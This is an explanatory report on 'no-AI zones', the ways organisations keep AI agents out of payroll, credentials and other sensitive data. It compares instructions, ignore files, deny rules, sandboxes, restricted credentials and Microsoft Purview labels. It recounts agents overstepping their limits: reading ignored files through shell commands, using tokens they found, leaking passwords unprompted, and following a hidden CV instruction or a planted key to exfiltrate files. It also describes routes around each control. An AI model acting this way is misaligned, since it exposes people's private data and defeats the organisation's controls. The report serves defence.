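# No-AI Zones: Keeping AI Agents Out of Sensitive Data and Systems

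## What is a no-AI zone, and why would an organisation create one?

A no-AI zone is a set of data or interfaces that an organisation technically prevents AI agents from reading or operating, while authorised people can still use it. Zones typically cover data such as payroll files, medical records and stored passwords, and interfaces such as a bank's payment page. Zones are needed because companies now connect AI models to the same folders, mailboxes and accounts that their staff use.

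Take a company of 20 people. It keeps salaries in a payroll folder and receives job applications, sick notes and complaints in an HR inbox. It also runs one office agent, which any employee can ask to find documents, sort mail or draft replies. The owner has told the agent to stay out of payroll.

### Agents, tools, context, indexes and caches

An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it read data and take actions over several steps. The model by itself only turns input into output. The software supplies tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as reading a file, searching email or opening a web page. Suppose the office manager asks which supplier contracts expire this year. The model produces a call to the search tool, and the software runs the search and returns the text of the matching documents. The model then produces another call or an answer.

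A model's context is the text and images it processes to produce its next output. This includes the user's question, the agent's standing instructions and whatever the tools have just fetched. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) points out that the model processes a retrieved company record together with the user's question, so the answer can contain data that the user had no right to see.

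To find documents quickly, an agent usually searches an index, which is a searchable copy or representation of the documents. Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot* describes two kinds. A keyword index maps words to their locations in documents. A vector index stores mathematical representations of what documents contain, so a search for "pay" can also find a file that only mentions "salary". A cache is a stored copy of data or results, kept to save time or money. Because indexes and caches are copies, locking the payroll folder does not by itself lock them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, notes that a cached result can survive after the agent has lost access to its source.

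### What an agent inherits from its user

Most AI office assistants work with the access rights of the person using them. According to a 2026 Microsoft whitepaper on rival AI tools, the user signs in and consents to the application, which then receives a token that represents both of them and lets it fetch whatever the user may open. In May 2026 Microsoft asked four products (its own Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise) to summarise files in SharePoint, its document store for organisations. All four opened an ordinary file that the user had access to, and none could open a file that was closed to the user.

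Some agents have their own access rights, which may far exceed those of the person using them. Stanford's *Know Your Risks*, the university's rules for agents, separates assistants that act under one person's credentials from workflow agents that run under departmental or service credentials, often with elevated privileges. Norris and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cravath, describe a hypothetical company that rejects proposed limits on access and connects an internal agent to its live databases. A week later, an intern tells the agent that he is a board member preparing for a meeting, and it gives him a list of acquisition targets taken from old board minutes.

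Inheriting the user's rights should prevent that kind of accident. It doesn't solve what is probably the more common problem, which is that people are allowed to open much more than they ever do. Microsoft has warned administrators that Copilot draws on everything a user can access, including broadly shared files that the user does not know exist. Microsoft says such files come about when people save a document into a folder without checking who else can see the folder, or share it with a large group because that is easier than picking names. Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* adds causes in the settings, including sites set to public, sharing links that default to everyone, and a built-in group called "everyone except external users".

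At the 20-person company, the office manager might have saved a copy of the salary spreadsheet in the all-staff folder two years ago, meaning to move it later. Nobody would have noticed, because nobody browses that folder. If a junior designer then asks the agent what people at the company earn, the search tool returns the spreadsheet, even though every permission check gave the correct result.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* takes that as proof that the real fault lies with permissions and the upkeep of data, and the argument is hard to dispute. It still recommends restricting Copilot's discovery in the obvious high-risk areas first, then looking for less obvious oversharing, because a mature company has too many files to fix by hand before switching the assistant on. The designer's case shows the limit of this advice, since a rule that covers the payroll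 folder doesn't protect a copy that somebody left outside it.

### Permission, exclusion, approval and capability exclusion

An ordinary permission determines which people may see or change something. An exclusion bars all agents from reading or operating it, even when the person instructing them is fully authorised. An approval step lets the agent go ahead once a person agrees. A capability exclusion removes a tool or a kind of action from the agent altogether, whatever data is involved.

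The office manager runs payroll and has every right to open a payslip. This is how each control, used alone, would treat her and the agent working for her:

| Control | She opens the payslip herself | The agent reads it for her | The agent emails it to the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion of the payroll folder | Yes | No | No, it has no payslip to send |
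| Approval step for reading and sending | Yes | If she agrees | If she agrees |
| Capability exclusion of sending email | Yes | Yes | No |

Zhou and Zhang's terms help explain the exclusion row. They use "authority" for everything a person or agent may access or bring about, and "grant" for the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, within limits that the organisation sets. An exclusion is one of those limits, so the office manager keeps her authority over payslips but cannot grant it to an agent.

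In the same vocabulary, an approval is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. It is a much weaker barrier than an exclusion because a person can give it with one hurried click. Approvals suit actions whose results a person can inspect beforehand. Stanford requires human approval before an agent communicates externally, changes permissions, publishes, spends, deletes, deploys software or updates a system of record. The list does not include reading. If approval is required only before sending, the payslip is already in the agent's context by the time anyone sees the request, and if an outside company hosts the model, that company has already received the payslip.

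Capability exclusion can leave an agent with most of its usefulness. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports an example from Igor Epshteyn, chief executive of the software firm Coherent Solutions, of an agent that may draft an email or a Slack message but may not send it. Most of the time saved is in the drafting. However, removing the send tool blocks only one way for data to get out, because the agent can still read a salary and show it to the wrong colleague in its answer.

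### Data or interface, blocklist or allowlist

An organisation can bar AI agents from data, such as the contents of the payroll folder, or from an interface, such as the payroll application where someone approves the monthly pay run. Each leaves gaps that the other would close. An agent barred only from the folder might still click "approve" in the application, and one barred only from the application might read the same figures in an exported spreadsheet.

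Banks face the interface problem with agents that come from outside the organisation. Mills reported in *Scoop* in October 2026 that unvetted AI agents were getting into US bank accounts and that banks including Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were racing to contain the risk. A customer is entitled to see her own balance and share it with anyone. The bank is concerned about software operating the account, so a rule about data alone would not address that concern.

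An organisation can also choose between a blocklist, which names what the agent may not access, and an allowlist, which names the only things it may access. If the office manager creates a folder called "Bonuses 2027", a blocklist that names only "Payroll" lets the agent read the new folder immediately, while an allowlist keeps the agent out until someone adds it. Forgetting an entry on a blocklist therefore exposes sensitive data, whereas forgetting one on an allowlist keeps the agent from something it needs. Stanford prescribes an allowlist for tools, tells staff to disable plugins they do not need, and recommends limiting what an agent retrieves to particular folders.

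### What organisations want to prevent

An AI agent can disclose sensitive data by accident, without an attacker or a fault in the permissions. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) describes coding agents that put more than 13,000 images into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. A no-AI zone around the customer database would prevent an agent from taking screenshots of it, because the agent could not open it.

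Attackers can also misuse an agent deliberately by hiding instructions in the text it reads. A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads in the same context, and it can treat a sentence in a document as a command. This attack is called prompt injection. In the 20-person company, the obvious way in is the HR inbox, because anyone can write to it. An applicant could send a CV with a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to find the latest salary file and attach it to the reply. Stanford tells staff to treat retrieved documents and web pages as untrusted input because of this risk. Zhou and Zhang describe keeping such text from gaining authority merely by entering the context as one of the field's basic difficulties. Excluding payroll does not stop the injection, but it limits what a hijacked agent can reach, which may be the most it can do. It also does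 not protect the sick notes, which are in the same inbox as the attacker's email and which the owner has not mentioned.

Legal risk is another reason to create a no-AI zone. Norris and colleagues note that privacy rules apply to the collection and processing of data by AI models, so an organisation can be in breach as soon as an agent reads a file, even if nothing leaks. They add that putting trade secrets into an AI system without a nondisclosure agreement may forfeit their legal protection. Stanford names two US laws, FERPA (student records) and HIPAA (health information), as sources of legal exposure for agents that automate internal work. Banks also face pressure from regulators, who were pressing lenders in June about data access, governance controls and outside vendors, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

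Lastly, an agent may go beyond its task without outside prompting. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a routine code review in which an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file. It instead collected all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords, which nobody had asked for. Ordinary permissions are weak against this because the assistant was using access it had been given. An exclusion would have had to cover the passwords before anyone knew that a code review could expose them.

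### Current practice

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 2026) is the fullest recent account of organisations restricting their own agents. It describes several large and mid-sized American banks that were restricting agents they had built themselves, after experimental OpenAI models got into other companies' systems. The banks were already blocking outside agents from operating in customer accounts and making transactions. Four people familiar with the matter said that a number of banks now limit what internal agents can access, for instance by separating them from critical systems. Two of them said that banks restrict the credentials they give agents and isolate testing environments from daily operations. Only one source said that banks keep passwords and records beyond agents' reach, which is the measure closest to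 a no-AI zone.

The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, specifies that the "records" are activity records and explains that banks do not want an agent to be able to alter the evidence of what it has done. So this exclusion has less to do with confidentiality than with preventing tampering with the logs. The password rule restricts access to both data and interfaces, since a password is itself data and an agent that never sees it cannot log in with it. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that has started to use a human employee's credentials, which suggests that they do not expect the separation to hold every time.

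The same account also describes measures that restrict agents without excluding them. Banks limit how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do. They are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent, and testing backup processes for loan processing and fraud detection in case they have to disconnect one. The News International reports that some of the access controls already existed and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. Overall, banks are treating an agent rather like an employee, with defined credentials, permissions and limits.

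Elsewhere, many employees are connecting agents to sensitive data themselves. In September 2026 trade outlets reported that nearly half of employee-built agents have access to employee or HR data. The figure comes from a Clutch survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers, summarised by Tilo. Of those workers, 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of that group, roughly 670 people, had succeeded. Among these builders, 49% said their agent could reach employee or HR data, 73% said customer or client data, and 33% said financial records. The 49% amounts to a little under a third of everyone surveyed.

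Clutch ran the survey itself and has a stake in the subject. It lists agencies for businesses to hire, and the page carrying one of its earlier surveys, Hicklen's *Winners, Losers, and the Real Impact of AI on Workers*, invites readers to compare AI companies. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may not know what they have connected. Some 74% said they knew exactly what data their agent could access, but Clutch doubts this, because an agent attached to several systems may reach more than its builder realises. The precise percentages therefore deserve little weight. Still, 49% said their agent had sent something it should not have, and 42% said it had deleted or changed something it should not have. These answers are harder to dismiss, because people have no obvious motive to invent such mistakes.

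The owner of the 20-person company has done more than many of those builders and much less than the banks. Telling the agent to stay out of payroll adds a sentence to its context, alongside all the emails and documents it reads. The file-reading tool still works on the payroll folder, and when the office manager makes a request, the agent's token still gives it her permission to open the folder. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent has available from the actions it is authorised to take, and the owner has changed only the authorisation. The payroll folder becomes a no-AI zone when software blocks the agent's request to read it, whatever the model outputs.

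## Which technical layers can keep an agent out of a file or database?

An organisation can put six layers between an agent and a file. The weakest is the owner's instruction. Next is an ignore file, which lists files the agent's software should leave alone, and then a deny rule, which makes the same software refuse a named tool or path. A sandbox moves the check to the operating system. The two strongest layers are giving the agent credentials that do not open the data and keeping the data off every machine and network the agent can reach. The layers are ordered by how much has to go wrong before sensitive data, such as a salary, enters the agent's context. One bad model output is enough to get past an instruction, whereas data kept out of reach is exposed only if somebody brings it in.

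Coding agents provide the best evidence on these layers because their makers have documented what each barrier misses. Most can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, so they have many ways to open a file. An office agent that can run commands poses the same problem. The first four rows below assume such an agent on the office manager's computer, with the payroll folder on the same disk. In the last two rows, the owner has moved the folder.

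| Layer | What enforces it | Effect on the payroll folder | How a salary can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nothing | The agent is less likely to open it | The model requests the file anyway |
| Ignore file | The agent's file tools | Those tools skip the folder or refuse to open it | A shell command reads the file |
| Deny rule | The agent's software, before each tool call | The software refuses its own file tools and any command it recognises as reading the folder | A script opens the file itself |
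| Sandbox | The operating system | No shell command can open the folder, whatever its wording | A file tool or add-on outside the sandbox reads it |
| Credentials without access | The file server or database | The server refuses the agent's account | The agent finds another login, or a copy |
| Data kept elsewhere | Nothing needs to | The agent has no folder to open | Someone pastes, uploads or connects the data |

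### Written instructions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md into the model's context. Other coding agents use a similar file, often called AGENTS.md. A developer can write "never open the payroll folder" in such a file. Anthropic says in its documentation that these instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows.

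In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to measure what a rules file achieves. Four coding agents worked through small programming projects with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of the same length, or neither. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. Three of the agents also met planted temptations, such as an old route into a service marked "do not use", or an access token with far wider powers than the task needed. Dhuri put a gate in front of the service, which used a filter with no AI model to block and log forbidden requests.

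In 90 steps behind the gate, agents sent forbidden requests in five, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate stopped them all. With no gate and only the neutral file, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused three of them. Because of a mistake in the script, no agent was tested with the rules file but no gate, so Dhuri could not measure how much the file alone would have helped. One result hints that the file has some effect. In all five runs without it, OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, used a token it had found. With the file, it tried one found token, an administrator's token from a backup, and the gate blocked it before it reached the service. Five runs are too few to prove much, but instructions probably do reduce attempts, so they are worth writing.

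The rules file also told the agents to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, though the tasks did not call for one and another line in the file told the agents to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The owner's instruction will conflict with the office manager's request in a similar way when the manager asks for a summary of staff costs, and whether the agent follows the instruction or the request may depend on the model.

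Instructions are least effective when the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps and a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences rely on what the user wants, and the user appeared to want the credentials sent.

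Training has made prompt injection much less likely to succeed. Anthropic puts the success rate of such attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The second figure is the relevant one for the 20-person company because an applicant could email the HR inbox many times.

### Ignore files

An ignore file is a text file that lists files to leave out, by name or pattern. Most copy the format of .gitignore, which developers use to keep files out of version control, the system that stores a project's past versions. The effect of an entry varies considerably between products.

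Docker's *Ignoring files* documents one of the stricter designs, .agentsignore. The agent's file tools omit matching files from listings and searches, and refuse to read, write or edit them. The tools resolve each path before checking it, so an unusual spelling won't bypass the check. They protect files listed in .gitignore much less, hiding them from listings but still opening them on request. But .agentsignore governs only the file tools, and Docker warns that it "is not a sandbox", because a shell command can still print a blocked file. For a real boundary, Docker advises restricting the shell as well, or running the agent in a sandbox.

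Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has the same gap. According to Cursor's *Ignore files*, the agent cannot open a file listed in .cursorignore, but terminal commands may still read it, and so may outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding tools to agents.

Whether Cursor's ignore lists keep its agent out of a file depends on how the agent tries to read the file and whether the project uses Git, according to posts on the company's forum. A user of a February 2026 version found the agent reading a .env file, where developers often keep passwords, although such files are on Cursor's default ignore list. A staff member explained in *Cursor IDE Agent Reads .env file!* that the default list applied only to indexing, and that a .cursorignore file would stop the agent's read tool. It did, but the user reported that the agent, when pressed,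 got the contents with a terminal command. In a newer reply in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, staff said that Cursor's sandbox does apply .cursorignore to terminal commands, but only in projects that use Git, the most common version control system, which a payroll folder probably doesn't use.

Cursor describes .cursorignore as "best effort". In *Excluding files from AI*, ManfredKellermann asked whether that meant there was no guarantee, which would rule out Cursor for their company. A staff member confirmed that there was no guarantee, but called the wording legally conservative and the file "fairly robust" in practice.

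Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, asks for explicit approval before it views or edits a file with an ignore entry, according to JetBrains' *aiignore*, so the entry keeps Junie out only if the user refuses. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests were presumably harmless, and that users paid less attention the more prompts they saw.

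Unlike some other products, Claude Code has no ignore file. Anthropic says that a .claudeignore file has no effect and tells users to move its entries into deny rules.

Because the differences are confusing, a program called aiignore-cli generates the right files for seven coding tools. Pkg Stats' *aiignore-cli* lists the program's reliability ratings: high for JetBrains AI, medium for Claude Code, Windsurf and Aider, low for Cursor and Gemini CLI, and none for GitHub Copilot, which has no ignore file for individual developers. Some of the one-line reasons given for the ratings are too generous. According to the entry for Claude Code, a rule against reading a file also covers shell commands, but Anthropic says it covers only commands that the software recognises. The high rating for JetBrains AI seems inconsistent with Junie's approval question, unless the rating refers to a different JetBrains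 product.

According to the program's own documentation, an agent with a shell can get round the ignore file in all seven tools. This weakness probably matters more than the ratings. Copilot offers organisations a separate feature called content exclusion, but *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) quotes GitHub as saying that neither Copilot's command-line agent nor its agent mode in code editors supports it.

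### Deny rules

A deny rule makes the agent's software block a tool, a file path or a site. When the model outputs a request to read a payslip, Claude Code checks the request against its rules before acting on it. It checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Office software similarly checks sensitivity labels, and browser agents check lists of blocked sites.

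Anthropic says that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction hidden in a CV cannot override them. A company can also deliver the rules through central settings that employees cannot override. This is worth doing partly because, on a computer with neither central settings nor a company login, a user-installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

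A rule against reading the payroll folder applies to Claude Code's tool for opening files. Anthropic says Claude Code also makes a best-effort attempt to apply the rule to searches and to files that the user attaches. The rule also covers shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a named file, and links elsewhere on the disk that lead to a payslip, because Claude Code checks where a link ends. It does not cover a script that opens the file itself, or a command that works through a whole folder without naming the file. Claude Code can check only the text of a command, which doesn't always show which files the command will open. Anthropic therefore says that a rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names.

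Roy, at the University of Iowa, found that such rules take a lot of work to keep up to date. Roy's group runs a coding agent on a fluid simulation program and wanted to keep the agent out of the files containing the group's unpublished models. Over five weeks, the deny list for one folder and one file grew from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names and the last added none, which makes the list look nearly complete. The last revision fixed an oversight, since fifteen commands were on the list for the folder but not for the file. The rule format has no way to apply one set of rules to two targets, so a person has to notice every omission.

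The same list also blocked legitimate work. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together and only one command contained a guarded name, but the software refused the whole chain.

### Removing a tool altogether

In Claude Code, a deny rule that names only a tool removes that tool from the model's context. A deny rule that also includes a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls as the model makes them. The first kind, a capability exclusion, is much easier to get right.

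The difference matters most for the shell. When a rule blocks one command, the model can request another that does the same job, whereas removing the shell leaves the agent with no way to run either. An office agent that sorts mail and drafts letters would lose little without a shell, and removing it would close the main gap in both ignore files and deny rules. A coding agent needs the shell to build and test programs, which is why its makers put so much effort into more selective controls.

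Anyone who removes a tool has to check for others that do the same thing. Anthropic notes that even with its web tool restricted, Claude Code can still reach the network if the shell can download pages. A similar tool may also have a different name, as the shell does in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, though Anthropic applies rules against the ordinary shell to that one too. An MCP program may also include its own way of reading files, but a single rule can remove every MCP tool.

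### Sandboxes

A sandbox enforces its limits when a program tries to open a file, however the agent phrased the command. Claude Code's sandbox applies to each shell command and every process the command starts. If the sandbox's settings block access to a folder, a script that gets past a deny rule still can't open the files in it.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the things that run outside it include the built-in file tools, MCP programs on the same computer and hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Claude can reach a file through the file tools or through the shell, and the guide warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

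In Claude Code, an administrator can use one read deny rule to keep both the file tools and shell commands out of a payroll folder. This works when the sandbox is on, because Claude Code adds its read deny rules to the sandbox's configuration. A block set only in the sandbox settings does not stop the file tools from opening the folder. The deny rule is also preferable because, according to the University of Vermont, employees can widen what the sandbox lets commands read but cannot undo a deny rule that the organisation has set centrally. Another central setting can stop them from widening the sandbox.

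Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it does not run on Windows without a Linux layer. When it is on, commands can by default read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless someone lists those files as off limits. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. Administrators can switch off both fallbacks, and should do so for a no-AI zone. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in hardened environments, uses a stricter set-up that tests every restriction before the agent starts, including by trying to get around it, and discards the environment if a test fails.

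Roy considered fifteen ways the protected text could reach the agent and worked out which remain open with both controls in place. The deny rules and the sandbox both cover two, the sandbox alone covers seven, and the deny rules alone cover one, which leaves five that neither covers. Roy tested only two of the fifteen and derived the rest from the vendor's documentation and the way shells work. The counts therefore describe one configuration and don't measure how often an agent would get through.

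All five uncovered routes use something the rules already permit. One is the compiler, the program that turns source code into a working application. It has to read the secret models to build the simulation, and it can also print what it reads. Another is version control, which can return an earlier copy of a file. Roy wanted a simple rule that would let the compiler read these files but block the agent from reading them. Only the written instruction can express that rule, but it can't enforce it. Deny rules and sandboxes restrict access by command and path, not by which program will use the contents.

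The 20-person company would have the same difficulty with payroll software on the office manager's computer. The software needs access to the payroll folder, so an agent that can start the software and read its reports can see payroll data without having access to the folder itself.

A company can also isolate more of the agent. Anthropic built Cowork around a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Programs inside it can reach the folder that the user has selected and a configuration folder, but nothing else on the disk. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic then moved out the software that drives the model, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It moved local MCP programs out too. The code that the agent writes still runs inside. The isolation also prevents customers' security software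 from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

None of this protects a file within the selected folder. In an attack that an outside party reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to function. Anthropic has since closed this route, but keeping payroll files out of the selected folder is still safer.

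### Credentials that cannot open the data

An organisation can give an agent its own account with narrower rights, instead of letting it inherit the office manager's. In a database, that account might be allowed to read the table of names and job titles but not the table of salaries. The database then rejects every salary query from that account, whichever tool sends it, so nobody has to predict what the agent might type.

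Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can change live data. Read-only access limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't keep data confidential. In a no-AI zone for payroll, the agent's account must not be able to read salaries.

Roy describes a similar setup on one computer. A second user account holds the protected files, and the agent may only ask that account to build a named version of the program. The account runs a fixed procedure that the agent cannot edit and sends back a filtered reply. A full error message may quote a line of the secret code, but the agent can't find its own mistakes if the reply contains only "passed" or "failed". Roy concludes that the filter is the actual security control.

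The office manager could do the same with a small service that tells the agent only whether this month's pay run has gone through, which discloses almost nothing. If she later adds total pay by department, the service would also disclose the salary of anyone who is the only employee in their department.

A restricted account also helps only as long as the agent cannot find credentials that give it more access. OpenCode's use of the token in Dhuri's experiment is one example. Dhuri's test software also accidentally left the keys to four AI companies' services in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four when it listed its settings. In an office, the likely equivalents are a password in a spreadsheet or a browser that is still logged in.

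### Using a secret without reading it

Agents often need a password or key to do their job, and they can use it without seeing it. Software that the agent can't access can hold the secret and add it to a request just before the request goes out. A password manager similarly fills in a login form so that an employee can get into an account without seeing the password.

In Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls masking, a shell command that looks for the key finds a meaningless placeholder and puts it in its request to, for example, a code-hosting service. The request has to pass through a proxy, a relay that runs outside the sandbox. If the destination is on the list for that key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. The service accepts the request, and neither the command nor anything it logs contains the key.

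The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder with the real key. If it can't, the service receives the placeholder and rejects it, so the request fails without exposing the key. If the administrator names no destinations for a key, the proxy will send the real key to every site that the sandbox allows. An administrator can also mask just the secret part of a file by describing its pattern, but if the pattern matches nothing, commands can generally read the real file by default. Anthropic recommends blocking the whole file where the pattern might miss.

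Other Anthropic products follow the same principle. The web version of Claude Code keeps credentials for code repositories outside the agent's sandbox, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. Cowork on a desktop leaves credentials in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. When Cowork runs in the cloud, Anthropic calls connected services from its own servers, so the services' tokens never enter the sandbox.

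All this prevents an attacker who hijacks the agent from stealing the secret and using it later, but the agent can still access whatever the secret opens. An agent that gets into the payroll application with a password it never saw can read every salary there. An owner who wants to keep the agent away from both passwords and payroll data therefore has to withhold the login as well.

### Data that is not there

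An organisation doesn't have to write or maintain access rules for data that is only on machines and networks the agent can't reach. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. According to Anthropic, Cowork's cloud sessions cannot reach private addresses on a customer's network by default. With that default in place, neither service can reach a payroll server in the office.

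Moving a sensitive file to another folder may not keep an agent out of it. In *Cursor reads .env even though it is on .cursorignore*, a Cursor staff member suggested storing secrets outside the project directory when the agent runs commands without asking. That makes an accidental read less likely, but a shell command can usually open files elsewhere on the disk. Roy's protected files were also in the project's version history, so the agent could still have reached them if they had been deleted from the folder. An office should check for old copies in synchronised folders, backups and exported spreadsheets too.

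Connectors and people can still give an agent data that was kept separate from it. Anthropic says that Cowork can reach only the selected folder until the user adds connectors, which link it to services such as email or a document store. An employee can also paste a payslip into the conversation, which file controls will not detect. Separation also rules out some useful work, since an agent that cannot reach payroll data cannot help with payroll, just as Roy's simulation would not build without its secret models.

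The owner of the 20-person company could move payroll to a separate service and never connect the agent to it. But if the agent still works through the office manager's own account, and that account can open the new service, the agent can still reach the salaries.

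## Do confidentiality labels keep an office assistant out?

A confidentiality label can keep Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from using a document's contents. This works only if someone labels the document, an administrator writes a rule for that label, and Microsoft's software applies the rule correctly. Any of these steps can fail, and in early 2026 the software failed to apply such rules correctly.

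Labels do have one advantage over folder rules, which is that they travel with the file. If the office manager copied a labelled salary spreadsheet into the all-staff folder, a rule on the label would still protect it.

### How a label becomes an exclusion

A sensitivity label is a tag on a document or email, such as Confidential, that other software can act on. The tag alone does not exclude Copilot. An administrator also has to create a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that blocks software from processing or sending content that matches a label or pattern. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that projects fail when a file is labelled Highly Confidential but no rule for Copilot refers to that label.

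The administrator writes the rule in Purview, Microsoft's set of data-protection tools, by choosing Copilot as where the policy applies and listing the labels to exclude. In Microsoft's example, a fictional company uses five labels and excludes two, Personal and Highly Confidential. Copilot can still use documents labelled Public, Internal or Confidential.

Suppose the 20-person company labels its payroll documents Confidential and excludes that label from Copilot. The office manager then asks Copilot how staff costs have changed this year.

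1. She types the question. If the company has also set up a rule for prompts, the software checks her typed text for patterns such as passport or card numbers, and Copilot refuses to answer if it finds one. Her question contains none.
2. Copilot searches the company's files and emails with her permissions. It finds the annual budget and three payroll spreadsheets.
3. The DLP policy checks the label on each item. The budget is labelled Internal and the spreadsheets are labelled Confidential.
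4. The policy withholds the contents of the spreadsheets. Only the budget's contents reach the model.
5. Copilot answers from the budget. It may still list the spreadsheets among its sources, and it displays a notice that a policy restricted some content.

Permissions decide which items the search can return, and the policy then removes some of them for Copilot alone.

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), from *Microsoft 365 for IT Pros*, an independent guide to Microsoft's office software, describes a test in which Copilot refused to disclose labelled content. The writer sent a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

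The wording of such refusals used to vary, but in July 2026 Microsoft introduced a standard notice for content that a policy has restricted (Microsoft, 2026). *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) explains that organisations can now also choose where the link in the notice leads. The notice helps the office manager because, without it, an answer based only on the budget could look complete.

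The policy also applies to open files. Microsoft says that if she opens an excluded spreadsheet in Excel, Copilot's features there stop working, except for some that do not refer to the file's contents or do not use a language model.

### What the policy does not cover

Microsoft documents several limits. These are the ones most likely to affect the 20-person company:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
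| Excluded items can still appear as citations | The office manager sees a file called "Redundancy costs" in the list of sources |
| The policy covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 | Copilot can summarise a labelled email from 2024 about a pay dispute |
| The policy does not cover calendar invitations | Copilot can use the notes in an invitation to a disciplinary meeting |
| The policy does not scan files that users upload with a question | The office manager uploads a payslip and asks Copilot to explain it |
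| A policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot | The owner excludes a label at noon, and Copilot still uses those files at two |

The citation limit is intentional, since Microsoft blocks an item's contents but not its name. Bertram's October 2026 tutorial still lists citations and titles among the things that leak after the policy is turned on. A separate problem is that a reader or a model can work things out from a title.

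At the start of December, files uploaded or linked in Copilot prompts also still went unscanned. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026) advises security chiefs that this will continue until a feature Microsoft has announced reaches preview. Most of the features announced at Microsoft's Ignite conference are due to enter public preview in January 2027. Uploading is a deliberate act by someone who already has the file, unlike the accidental exposure of a forgotten spreadsheet. But a no-AI zone is meant to bind authorised people too, and the office manager can override it by uploading a file without asking anyone.

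A new policy may take more than four hours to start working. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) found in tests that some new policies, including one to stop Copilot from using external email, took days to take effect. An administrator should confirm that the policy blocks a real request before relying on it.

External email needs its own control because an applicant who writes to the HR inbox will not have applied the company's labels. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from referring to, summarising or drawing on emails from outside the organisation. Microsoft planned to start the preview in June 2026 and has postponed the start of general release from late July 2026 to late January 2027. The setting would keep Copilot from using a CV with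 hidden instructions, but it would also block every other CV that applicants send by email.

The policy also applies only to certain assistants. Microsoft's documentation lists Copilot, Copilot Chat, Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and the prebuilt agents in Copilot. According to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026), by November 2026 it also covered Microsoft Cowork, an agentic assistant distinct from Anthropic's Cowork. A company that connects another maker's agent to the same documents can't assume the policy will restrict that agent.

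### Files outside Microsoft's cloud

Until 2026 the policy protected only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file stores. The software used a file's web address in one of those stores to look up its label, so it could not check a spreadsheet saved only on a laptop.

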